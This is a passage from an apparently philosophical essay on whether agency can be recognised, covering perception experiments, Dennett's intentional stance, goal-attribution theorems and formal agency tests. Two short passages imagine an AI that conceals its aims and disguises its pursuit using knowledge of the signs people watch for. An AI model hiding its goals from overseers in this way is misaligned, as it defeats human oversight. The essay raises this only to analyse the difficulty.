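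Twelve German adults chose among all six interactions. A simpler version used shorter clips, four of the interactions, and two options at a time. In that version, 40 German adults did about as well as 23 Shuar adults. The Shuar are hunters and gardeners in the Ecuadorian Amazon, and the Shuar participants had almost no experience with computers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

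| Interaction | Germans, six options | Germans, two options | Shuar, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasing | 88 | 73 | 80 |
| Courting | 85 | not used | not used |
| Following | 79 | 80 | 75 |
| Fighting | 69 | 83 | 71 |
| Playing | 65 | 83 | 88 |
| Guarding | 63 | not used | not used |
| All | 75 | 80 | 79 |
| Expected from guessing | 17 | 50 | 50 |

Guessing raises scores more when there are two options than when there are six. If people knew the answer for some clips and guessed the rest, they knew it for about 70% of clips in the six-option task and about 60% in the two-option task. German children aged four and five got nearly two thirds of the two-option questions right, while three-year-olds did no better than guessing.

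Germans and Shuar also made similar mistakes, wrongly choosing playing most often and chasing next. This suggests that the ability is not specific to one culture, although two cultures are too few to show that it is universal. Some of the cues are very simple. Chasers averaged 740 pixels per second and followers 137, so a program could separate chasing from following well by speed alone.

The scores probably overstate how well people read intentions in ordinary life. The experimenters paid the players each time a judge identified their interaction correctly, so the players had a reason to exaggerate. The experimenters then kept only the 24 clearest of 240 recordings. In earlier studies, when players received more detailed instructions and no such payment, viewers were right only 49% of the time.

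A more serious limitation is that a person steered every arrowhead, so the viewers had to work out what agents were doing, but never whether they were looking at agents. Later work with the Kreung, an indigenous people of Cambodia, has the same limitation. According to *Emotions and intentions are understood from biological motion across remote cultures*, the Kreung could recognise anger, fear, happiness, sadness and pride from points of light that traced the movements of Western bodies, but did no better than chance with love.

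Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl came closer to testing the first premise in 2009. They programmed one disc on a screen, the "wolf", to pursue another, the "sheep", among discs that moved at random. Viewers had to detect the chase, and the researchers could check their answers against the program. Viewers did well when the wolf headed almost straight for the sheep, and worse when it could stray further from the direct path.

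People have to search for even an obvious chase. *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* compares searching for a chase with searching for objects of the same colour. As the number of objects on the screen grows, search time rises twice as steeply for a chase as for objects of the same colour.

Gao, Newman and Scholl's experiment shows that people can distinguish some goal-directed movement from random movement. But the goal-directed object was a disc with a rule for approaching another disc, which is about as sophisticated as a thermostat. Whether people who spot the disc have recognised an agent depends on the theory of agency.

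Researchers who know the program can also check how much of it people pick up. In *Exploring the mental space of autonomous intentional agents*, Pantelis and Feldman (2010) gave each of 12 animated triangles a program of six numbers. Each number determined how strongly the triangle accelerated towards or away from its nearest neighbour at a certain range of distances. Fifteen students in two experiments watched groups of triangles and judged which ones behaved alike.

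Only one of the six numbers was clearly related to their judgements in either experiment. It governed what a triangle did when its neighbour was between 10 and 17.5 triangle lengths away, which was not even the most common distance. A small follow-up experiment suggested that the same number affected how friendly or hostile a triangle seemed. The students were therefore responding to something real in the programs, but they missed most of what was there and saw hostility in a rule about distances. (Pantelis and Feldman had encouraged them to think of the triangles as alive.)

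### Mistakes in both directions

People also see pursuit where there is none. In 2010 Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl showed people darts that moved at random but always pointed at a moving disc. The darts looked like a pack of wolves hunting the disc. This "wolfpack" illusion made people worse at detecting real pursuit. When people steered a disc themselves, they kept away from the darts that pointed at it.

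Barrett and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour false alarms of this kind. Suppose that missing a predator harms an animal 1,000 times as much as running away from nothing. The animal should run whenever the chance of a predator is above about 1 in 1,000, even if most of its alarms are false. Their data support this only partly. Participants wrongly chose chasing fairly often, as the theory predicts, but they wrongly chose playing even more often, although seeing play where there is none offers no protection.

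People sometimes feel inclined to attribute a mind to something but overrule the inclination. *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) describes an experiment in which Adam Arico and colleagues showed people pictures and asked them to say as quickly as possible whether each thing could feel pain, happiness or anger. People took longer to say no for insects and plants than for vehicles. Arico and colleagues think the delay is the time people need to resist an automatic response. The questions were about feelings rather than goals, but they believe the automatic response begins with classifying something as an agent.

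In Björnsson and Shepherd's own experiments, people were reluctant to attribute a mind to a machine for a questionable reason. Participants read about a machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that it was conscious. The average was 2.54 among those told that identical inputs would always make the machine behave identically, and 4.17 among those told that identical inputs could lead to different behaviour. In a later study, this detail also affected how far people agreed that the machine's beliefs and desires explained what it did.

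People who met the machine probably wouldn't notice the difference. If agency consists in pursuing goals successfully, there is no obvious reason to treat the two machines differently, so at least some participants were relying on something irrelevant.

### Chatbots

People agree about whether ants and rocks are agents, but not about whether chatbots are. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, cite a 2024 study by Anicker and Flaßhoff in which some people regarded a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others did not. There is no agreed answer to check either group against. The first premise of the argument is therefore weakest for the systems that prompted Gietelink Oldenziel's question.

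The related question of whether one is talking to a person has a right answer. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. In some conversations the program was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. When it was instructed to play a humanlike character, people took it for the person 73% of the time, so their judgments were worse than chance. Without those instructions, it fooled them much less often. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, passed for the person 23% of the time.

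These people were wrong about what they were talking to, but not necessarily about agency, since a chatbot may be an agent too. Their mistakes do show how a good cue can stop working. For most of history only people could hold a fluent conversation, so anyone who heard one could safely assume the speakers were people.

### Why the theorem does not forbid this

Despite these mistakes, people do read some intentions correctly, even though Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is compatible with any goals. Armstrong and Mindermann say the theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Since people do attribute goals to one another, and often agree, they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simplicity and that they did not learn from observation.

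A common model of how people infer goals makes it easier to see where these assumptions enter. In 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people understand actions by running planning in reverse. An observer has some idea how a rational agent would pursue each possible goal, and works back from the movements to the goal. Baker and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with people's, so their work is evidence about how people reason and not about how often they are right. Pantelis and Feldman write this type of inference as

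p(A | motion) ∝ p(motion | A) p(A)

Here A is a type of agent, including its goals and habits. The term p(motion | A) is the probability that such an agent would move as observed, and p(A) is the prior. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".

Suppose one dot trails another for ten seconds. This path has a probability of 1/10 if the dot is chasing and 1/1,000 if it is drifting at random. An observer who thought beforehand that one dot in ten was a chaser will be 92% sure of a chase, while an observer who thought one in a thousand was a chaser will be 9% sure. If they keep watching, they will normally come to agree, because a chaser and a drifting dot will eventually move differently.

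A cat running after a mouse may want the mouse and be good at chasing, or it may want to get away from it and always do the opposite of what would help. Here p(motion | A) is the same for both hypotheses, so seeing the motion doesn't change the prior odds between them. Yet hardly anyone who sees a cat run after a mouse considers that it may be trying to escape.

People must therefore favour the sensible explanation before they start watching. The experiments with infants suggest that they do so by nine months, though they could have learned a great deal by then. Evidence from newborns is more telling. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a research review, babies a couple of days old turn towards simple shapes that move as if alive, for example by setting off on their own or changing speed. This shows that babies begin with some bias towards things that behave like animals, though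 not that they attribute goals to them.

Perhaps people learn the rest from their own case. A child who reaches for a biscuit knows that she wants it, and might suppose that other people who reach for biscuits want them too. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has no such experience. But the child is still assuming that other people are like her, and observing them cannot confirm it. People are not always reliable about themselves either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values.

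### A judgement that only feels simple

If people rely on shared assumptions, a test for agency could rely on them too, once someone had written them down. Armstrong and Mindermann think writing them down is much harder than it seems. They compare it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that some of the things people find easiest are among the hardest to program. Judging whether someone has acted rationally seems easy in the way social skills seem easy to those who have them.

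One example is anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. Anyone can see that this is irrational, but it is much harder to say how much extra a particular person paid because of it, or why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A complete account of how people turn wants into actions would have to answer questions like these for every bias in every situation.

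A test for agency may not need a complete account of agency. People can tell a cat from a rolling ball, or chasing from fleeing, without knowing how anchoring affects the price of chocolate. They may not have to write down their assumptions either. A program can learn to recognise faces from labelled examples, and it could learn to recognise agents the same way. However, people would have to supply the labels, and the program would learn their mistakes too.

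The program would also have to learn from people who disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 comparison by Joan Miller, in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about the rational way to choose between certain gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

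Heider and Simmel's students, too, apparently shared enough assumptions to recognise a fight, but not enough to agree on what it was about.

### Unfamiliar minds and hidden aims

If natural selection gave people these assumptions, that is some reason to trust them, but not a very strong one. Selection cannot have favoured them just for predicting behaviour. Someone who believed that cats want to escape from mice, but always do the opposite of what they want, would predict cats' behaviour as well as someone who believed that cats want to catch mice.

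The two beliefs lead to different results only when someone acts on another's behalf. A parent who thought that a crying baby wanted to avoid food, and tried to help it do so, would leave few descendants. But natural selection favours parents who keep a baby alive, whether or not they understand what it wants. Babies usually want what keeps them alive, but adults can want things that don't, and Armstrong and Mindermann say that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's.

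People have a further reason to trust their judgements of other people and, to a lesser extent, of other mammals. They have similar brains and a common ancestry, so an assumption that holds for the observer is likely to hold for the creature being observed. This reason weakens as the creature becomes less like a human, and it does not apply to a machine built differently. Nobody has measured how well people recognise the goals of a complex mind unlike their own. The movements people judged in the experiments came from other people or from very simple programs, and testing a complex, unfamiliar mind would first require an independent way of knowing its goals.

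Systems that hide their aims are even harder to read. Barrett and colleagues' players earned money by making their intentions obvious, and viewers still misread a quarter of the clearest clips in the six-option task. A predator or a card cheat has the opposite incentive. People have presumably become better at noticing deception through long experience of deceiving one another, but they gained that experience with liars who had human faces and memories.

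Even a simple disguise can work. In Gao, Newman and Scholl's experiments, a wolf that strayed far enough from the direct path could pursue the sheep without viewers noticing. The researchers compared this to stalking. The hyperintelligent AI that Gietelink Oldenziel worried about could presumably find a much better disguise than approaching at an angle, especially if it knew which signs people look for. The fact that people recognise ants and cats as agents is no reason to think they would recognise such a system's goals.

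## The view that agency depends on the observer's description

Some writers deny that there is any difference between agents and non-agents apart from how an observer describes them. The arguments so far start from the assumption that there is such a difference, and concern whether tests, theorems or people can identify it. If these writers are right, there is no observer-independent difference for a test to detect or for a no-go theorem to prove undetectable. The view owes most to Daniel Dennett, although he did not hold it in its strongest form.

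### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics and what the thing is made of, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing works as designed, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act accordingly.

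Dennett thinks that if this strategy reliably predicts much of a thing's behaviour, the thing really does have beliefs and desires, because there is nothing more to having them than being predictable in this way. The strategy works almost all the time on people, and it also works on most other mammals. It even works a little on clams and thermostats.

The intentional stance also seems to work on furniture. Dennett imagines someone saying that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put. Dennett excludes the lectern because attributing beliefs to it doesn't improve the prediction. Everyone already knew what it would do and made up the beliefs to fit. With a chess computer, by contrast, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict the next move.

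This reply seems to make agency depend on how much the observer knows. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance to predict people, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat, so perhaps from their point of view people have no beliefs. Dennett answers with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors by telephone. The Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move, but Dennett argues that they overlook a real pattern unless they notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Observers can choose whether to adopt the stance, but Dennett calls the facts about how well it would work "perfectly objective".

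Others have taken this idea in opposite directions. jbkjr concludes that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, only a fact about how well the intentional stance models it for a given observer. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if treating a system as an agent is useful, that is good evidence that it is one. Dennett is closer to the second position, because he finds it intolerable that something might be a believer to one observer but not to a cleverer one.

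### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tries to specify what is objective here. He considers a picture made of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of ninety, where groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits. If nine dots are the wrong colour, locating each mistake takes about 10 bits, so a short rule plus a list of the mistakes takes little more than 90 bits. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

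Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer from around ten trillion of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move. The second method is vastly faster, but it will be wrong whenever the program plays badly. He thinks the way people predict one another saves a similar amount of effort and carries a similar risk of error.

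Taken literally, the definition does not exclude the lectern, because "It wants to stay where it is" is much shorter than a record of the lectern's position at every moment. To exclude it, one has to compare the description with rivals such as "it stays where it is", which is even shorter and predicts as much. Millhouse (2021) proposes a different criterion, under which a system is a good instance of a pattern if a short program can compute the interpretation from the system's physical states. That would count against any interpretation that needs a long, arbitrary table to match physical states with beliefs.

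### A goal for every system

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) put part of Dennett's idea into mathematics. They ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it were pursuing a goal, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more.

- The system's *policy* may involve chance, and the observer knows all of it.
- The *teleo-environment* is an imaginary world for the system to act in. It receives the system's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal of success or failure, which the system cannot see.
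- A policy is *optimal* for a teleo-environment if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once.

If a system's policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, an observer can say that the system believes it lives in that imaginary world and wants to succeed there, even if that world doesn't resemble the real one. McGregor and colleagues give the observer more freedom than work on inferring rewards from behaviour, which usually takes the environment as known and looks only for the goal.

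If observers have this much freedom in how they describe a system, they can interpret every system as an agent. They can always say that the system wants something it will get whatever it does, which makes every policy optimal.

That interpretation is useless for prediction, so one might require a teleo-environment in which the system's policy is the *only* optimal one, so that the goal and beliefs determine what the system does. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a teleo-environment exists if and only if the system is deterministic, meaning that its inputs and past actions determine its next action.

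A rock that rolls when kicked and otherwise stays put is deterministic in this sense. Its inputs are "kick" and "no kick", and its actions are "roll" and "stay". The following imaginary world singles out its policy.

1. At each step, the world kicks the rock with probability 1/2.
2. If the rock has always rolled after a kick and stayed put otherwise, the world tosses a coin, and heads counts as success.
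3. If the rock ever does anything else, success becomes impossible for good.

The rock gets a new toss at every step, so the probability that it eventually gets heads is 1. A rock that behaved normally for two steps and then stayed put after a kick would get only two tosses, so its probability of success would be 3/4. Any other departure would also lower the probability, so the real rock's policy is the only optimal one. An observer can therefore say that the rock believes it lives in this world and behaves as it does to get heads. The same construction works for a thermostat, or for an ant if ants are deterministic.

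If a machine turns left or right at random, an observer cannot find a goal for which that policy is the only optimal one. Suppose turning left succeeds with probability 0.7 and turning right with probability 0.4. Tossing a fair coin to decide succeeds with probability 0.55, which is worse than always turning left. If the two turns are equally good, tossing a coin is optimal, but so is always turning left.

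McGregor and colleagues note an exception for systems with limited memory. Suppose a driver needs the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she takes the wrong exit, and if she never does, she misses both. Turning off with probability 1/2 at each exit gets her home a quarter of the time, which is better than any other rule available to her.

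McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". It counts against the idea that systems with goals behave in a distinctive way that a test could detect. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they say their work calls into question a 2018 proposal by Laurent Orseau and colleagues for telling agents from other things by their behaviour.

The theorem defeats any test that counts a system as an agent whenever its behaviour is optimal for some goal in some imaginary world, because every system would pass. If the test required the behaviour to be uniquely optimal, a rock would pass and a gambler who decides by tossing a coin would fail. But few people would define agency either way. McGregor and colleagues suspect that it is rarely if ever fruitful to explain a real agent by saying that it thinks it must act exactly as it does or fail. Their framework cannot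 yet rank one interpretation above another, which they consider a crucial gap.

Dennett's standard of predictive economy rules out describing the rock as an agent in an imaginary world. One must write down everything the rock does before one can describe that world, so the description cannot make the rock easier to predict. However, economy cannot rule out describing the cat as wanting to escape from a mouse but always doing the opposite of what would help. Dennett rules this out by assuming at the start that the cat is rational, which is a normative assumption.

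### Four choices about a thermostat

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar view without a theorem. They start from four conditions for agency, which are that a system has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can check each condition only after making a choice that the system does not determine. Together these choices form a *reference frame*.

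Take the simple thermostat from earlier, which turns a heater on below 18 degrees and off above 22. The choices might go as follows.

| Condition | A choice that favours agency | A choice that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Draw it around the sensor and switch, which act on the heater outside | Draw it around the whole heated room, so that the heater is no longer outside |
| Source of action | Model only the temperature, switch and heater, so that the switch starts the heating | Include the person who chose 18 and 22, and trace the heating back to her |
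| Goal | Count keeping the room between 18 and 22 degrees as a goal | Count something as a goal only if it helps to predict more than the switching rule does |
| Adaptivity | Count any change of output in response to temperature | Count only changes in the switching rule, which never changes |

Abel and colleagues support each row with examples from elsewhere. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a person's stick may or may not count as part of the person, depending on how they are using it. In 2023, Zachary Kenton and colleagues developed a method for finding agents in causal models and noted that the result depends on which variables the model includes. One could also attribute to a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, the goal of keeping the temperature at 20 degrees, or to a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. In 1963, the engineer Lotfi Zadeh observed that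 every system is adaptive with respect to something.

Abel and colleagues call their argument philosophical and say they offer neither a rigorous definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof. They conclude that the agency of *any* system depends on the frame, but their examples don't quite support this. The examples concern some systems, or many, or nearly all, and show that a system such as a thermostat can be an agent in one plausible frame but not in another. A woman looking for her keys may be an agent in every plausible frame, and a rock may not be an agent in any.

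Some of the choices also have little to do with agency. Someone weighing a parcel must first decide whether to include the wrapping, but we don't conclude from this that weight depends on the observer. The choice about adaptivity seems to be between two meanings of the word. Once an observer specifies which one is meant, the thermostat's switching rule determines whether it is adaptive.

Abel and colleagues claim that the choices are arbitrary, which is stronger than claiming that someone has to make them. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) also treats goals and beliefs as things an observer attributes, and accepts that another observer might attribute different ones. But the observers in its examples have reasons for the goals they attribute. A designer takes a robot's goal from its specification, and a biologist's account of an organism's goal stands in for a hypothesis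 about its evolution. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that Dennett's standard, the power to predict and explain, might be a way to choose between frames.

### Whether a rock runs every program

Philosophers have had a similar argument about computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In 1988 Hilary Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, realises every finite automaton. If having a mind means running the right program, his result seems to imply that rocks have minds.

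Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the proof. Suppose an automaton alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock for seven minutes. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so its complete physical state is never the same twice. Let s1 be the set of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Now define two broader states:

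a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7

b = s2 or s4 or s6

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has gone through the automaton's states in the right order. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers replies that running a program requires the right counterfactuals. Whenever the rock is in state a, it must move to b, even if the surroundings are a little different. If the automaton has states that did not come up in those seven minutes, the rock must have matching states that would lead to the right successors. Putnam's construction guarantees neither condition. For example, a passing lorry might have shaken the rock into a physical state outside both a and b.

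Chalmers shows that this reply is not enough. Suppose an object contains a clock, which reliably goes through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever anyone sets it. One can group the combined states of the clock and dial so that the object runs every automaton that takes no input, with all the right counterfactuals.

It is harder to make an arbitrary object count as implementing an automaton that takes inputs, but adding a dial and a record of all past inputs is enough if the object's outputs already match the automaton's. With these additions, a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives even counts as running a program that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero either way.

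Chalmers therefore divides an automaton's state into components and also requires each component to correspond to a separate physical part that depends on the other parts in the right way. A fake could meet this requirement only if every part kept a record of all the others. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times its original size. Such fakes are logically possible but could not fit in the universe. Chalmers thinks they should not count either, and admits that his account needs a further condition to exclude them.

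*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as an automaton running a given program. Chalmers accepts that Putnam's rock reproduces such a sequence, so the disagreement is about whether the sequence is enough. That may be a hard question for consciousness, but it seems easier for goals. A film of an ant walking around a stone shows all the right movements, but nobody can test how the film would respond to a second stone.

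### Do counterfactuals keep the rock out?

Gietelink Oldenziel would agree about the film. In *The Intentional Agency Experiment*, he defines intention as "a certain constellation of counterfactuals". This protects his theory from Putnam's argument, which relies on what the rock actually did during one period.

It does not by itself protect the theory from McGregor and colleagues' argument. Their observer knows the rock's whole policy, including what the rock would do in situations that never occur, and can still attribute a goal to it.

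The experiment avoids their construction for a different reason: the experimenter fixes the world and the goal in advance. The experimenter scores the rock's choices against a causal model of the actual world, so nobody can excuse those choices by saying that the rock believes it lives in a world of coin tosses. The rock also does not respond to the announcement that its first action will fail, so it fails the second round whatever goal anyone proposes.

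But a test that excludes rocks may still admit things that aren't agents. Dennett recalls an electrician who told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. If an experimenter blocked the best path and then the next best, lightning might well pass several rounds. Gietelink Oldenziel could object that nobody can ask lightning a hypothetical question, but he said the same of ants. He also accepted that systems have actions only under some descriptions, so his verdicts depend on which description the experimenter chooses, much as Abel and colleagues would expect. Once the experimenter has chosen a description, the result depends on the system.

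### Velocity, temperature and belief

A fact can be relative without being arbitrary. A passenger on a train may be moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track and not moving at all relative to her seat. Her velocity is defined only relative to something, but once we specify the track, it is 100 kilometres per hour however we look at her. Anyone who knows the train's velocity relative to the track can convert one answer into the other. Some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame of reference.

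The term "reference frame" suggests that agency works the same way, and in one respect it does. Once all four choices about the thermostat are made, there is a fact about whether it meets the conditions. But there is no rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another. If the thermostat is an agent when the boundary is drawn around its switch, we can't infer whether the heated room is an agent. Nor has anyone shown which facts about agency, if any, are the same in every frame. Until someone defines these frames precisely, the comparison with physics is only suggestive.

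Dennett had a similar disagreement with the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson compared two interpretations of the same person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. The same temperature is 32 degrees on one scale and 0 on the other, and this doesn't make temperature unreal. Dennett thinks that interpretations can differ more deeply. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who have different accounts of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both accounts predict her behaviour well, but they sometimes disagree, and each is sometimes right when the other is wrong. These successes may follow no regularity that either observer could use to improve. In that case, Dennett says, the patterns that Brown and Jones describe are both real, no deeper fact favours one of them, and the choice is up to the observer.

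Brown and Jones still cannot interpret Ella however they like. If Jones decided that Ella wanted only to stand still, he would start losing his bets. Dennett also thinks that, for human beings, radically different interpretations that work equally well are a negligible problem in practice.

In his view, observers have less choice about how to describe a system as it becomes more complex. The switch in a simple thermostat could just as easily control the water level in a tank, so it is hard to insist that its states are about heat. Suppose engineers give the thermostat an eye to see people shivering, some knowledge of winter in Winnipeg, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. It is then hard to think of any other job the device could do. The simple thermostat is therefore a misleading guide to how much depends on the observer when the system is a person.

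If agency depends on the observer's description, a theorem that no test can always identify agents correctly means nothing until an observer chooses a frame that settles what counts as correct. Once the observer has chosen, the theorem may apply again. For instance, an observer might choose to call a program an agent if and only if it eventually does a certain thing. Even then, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can classify every program correctly. The argument that people recognise agents likewise becomes a claim about how well people predict things by treating them as agents, which experimenters can measure.

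### Predicting what a system will do next

In reply to jbkjr's post, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that the intentional stance cannot support the arguments people want to make about AI. In those arguments, an AI system does something new and catastrophic once it is deployed, usually because it is an agent with the wrong goal. But suppose "agent" means only that the intentional stance is a good way to predict the system. Even if the stance has worked in every situation so far, none of those situations involved a catastrophe, so its success is not a reason to expect it to work in a situation unlike any of them.

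Another commenter, Chris Leong, gave the example of a metal ball that seems to be pursuing a goal but is being moved by a magnet. An observer who attributes the goal to the ball may predict its motion very well until someone takes the magnet away. The change in motion will not surprise an observer who knows about the magnet.

jbkjr answered that we could require the stance to predict new situations too. Building a model that does this would take further assumptions about how the system works inside, but the stance would still explain what people mean by "agent". Shah agreed. He had already said that arguments about AI risk need something more, such as details of the mechanism or evidence about what kinds of systems training tends to produce.

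The two of them therefore accept that an observer may decide whether to call an AI system an agent. They care about how the system behaves in a new situation, which the observer does not decide. This matters most for the kind of system that originally worried Gietelink Oldenziel, one that conceals its aims. While such a system is behaving well, the simplest account of it may be that it wants to be helpful.

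### Worley's later view

Worley's 2021 comment under the same post went further than jbkjr's. He wrote that there is no observer-independent fact about whether anything, agent or not, "is" another thing. He based this on the problem of the criterion, an old puzzle about knowledge. Knowing anything seems to require a standard for telling what is true, but justifying that standard would require already knowing something. Worley thinks people escape this circle only by settling for what is useful.

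The commenter dxu replied that this confuses what people can know with what there is. The sky could have a colour even if nobody could be certain what it was. Worley answered that he was not denying that knowledge can have a basis, only that the basis is truth in the traditional sense. What counts as an agent depends on why someone wants to sort the world into agents and other things, and one of the most useful reasons is to predict the future.

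The view that agency depends on the observer's description is plausible as a claim about where to draw the line between agents and other systems. But many facts about the systems on either side of that line don't depend on the observer. Similarly, a forester may decide to call a plant a tree only if it is more than five metres tall, but her decision doesn't affect the plant's height.

The claim is also too general to count against testing for agency in particular. If it is true of everything, it is true of granite, which geologists can still identify. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Worley's 2018 objection that an ant might want sugar and still fail the test. That objection assumes there is a right answer about what the ant wants. He could restate it in terms of usefulness and say that the test would mislead people who relied on it, but that depends on who they are. A test that is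 good enough for a biologist watching ants may be useless to an engineer who suspects a program of hiding its aims.

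## Tests for agency that state their assumptions

People recognise agents using assumptions that nobody has fully written down. Several researchers have written down simpler assumptions and built tests for agency on them. Each test computes an answer from a record or description of a system, and anyone who accepts the assumptions can check the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem does not rule out such tests, because it concerns an observer who assumes nothing about how goals lead to behaviour, though it implies that the answers can only be as good as the assumptions.

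### Agent or device?

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation of a system's behavior. A *device* explanation gives a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* explanation gives a goal and predicts that the system will usually take the best action for reaching it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds equal probability, then updates with Bayes' rule after watching the system.

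They demonstrate this with a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. As a device, the triangle reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, which still allows more than 10^14 rules. As an agent, its goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it takes the best step towards that balloon with a fixed but unknown probability. The table converts their results into odds.

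| What the triangle does | Better explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | About 300 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than the perfect trip to the magenta one, because the blue balloon is hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there.

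The verdict depends on which explanations the observer allows. In another run, the triangle heads for one balloon and then turns towards a different one. The odds favour the device explanation by about a trillion to one if the observer assumes that agents can never change their minds, and the agent explanation by about 700 trillion to one if the observer assumes they can. Similarly, a triangle whose goal was to run in circles would count as a device, because running in circles is not on the observer's list of possible goals.

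One could try to avoid such lists by allowing every computable device and every computable goal, and favouring those with short descriptions. But the devices would then include programs that imitate agents, for example by working out the best route to the magenta balloon and taking it. Describing an agent as a device would take only a fixed number of extra bits, so the agent explanation could never be favoured over the device explanation by more than a fixed factor, however long the observer watched. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising slow programs, which would count against devices that imitate planners. But the agent explanations would incur no penalty for their planning, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising long descriptions of goals twice as heavily. That may work, but they give no principle for choosing the size of this extra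 penalty.

### Changing how the world works

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that a test like Orseau and colleagues', which considers only what a system actually does, could mistake a rock for an agent if the rock were exactly the right size to block a pipe. The paper therefore defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

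In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese should start going left if the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or if the cheese stays put but the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time.

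A further experiment tests whether the mouse treats its position as an end or a means. The experimenter makes the mouse's chance of getting cheese the same wherever it stands, then changes the ice again. If the mouse no longer adapts, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

The general procedure starts with a list of variables, each with a *mechanism*, the rule for how it responds to the others. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and records which others adapt. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism adapts to changes in something the system values, and stops adapting once the variable no longer affects anything.

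The mouse has to know about each change, and the Intentional Agency Experiment had the same difficulty with ants. Kenton and colleagues suggest leaving the change in place for many trials so that the animal can learn about it. This is better than blocking a path once, when the ant may not understand what has changed.

Systems that don't learn fail the test. If someone replaces a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat behaves as before and the room gets colder. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They also count the process of training an AI system as an agent, but generally not the trained system if it has stopped learning. By the same reasoning, an insect that acted purely on instinct would be an agent only together with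 the evolution that shaped it. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to whatever made them, but it is less helpful for understanding the insect itself.

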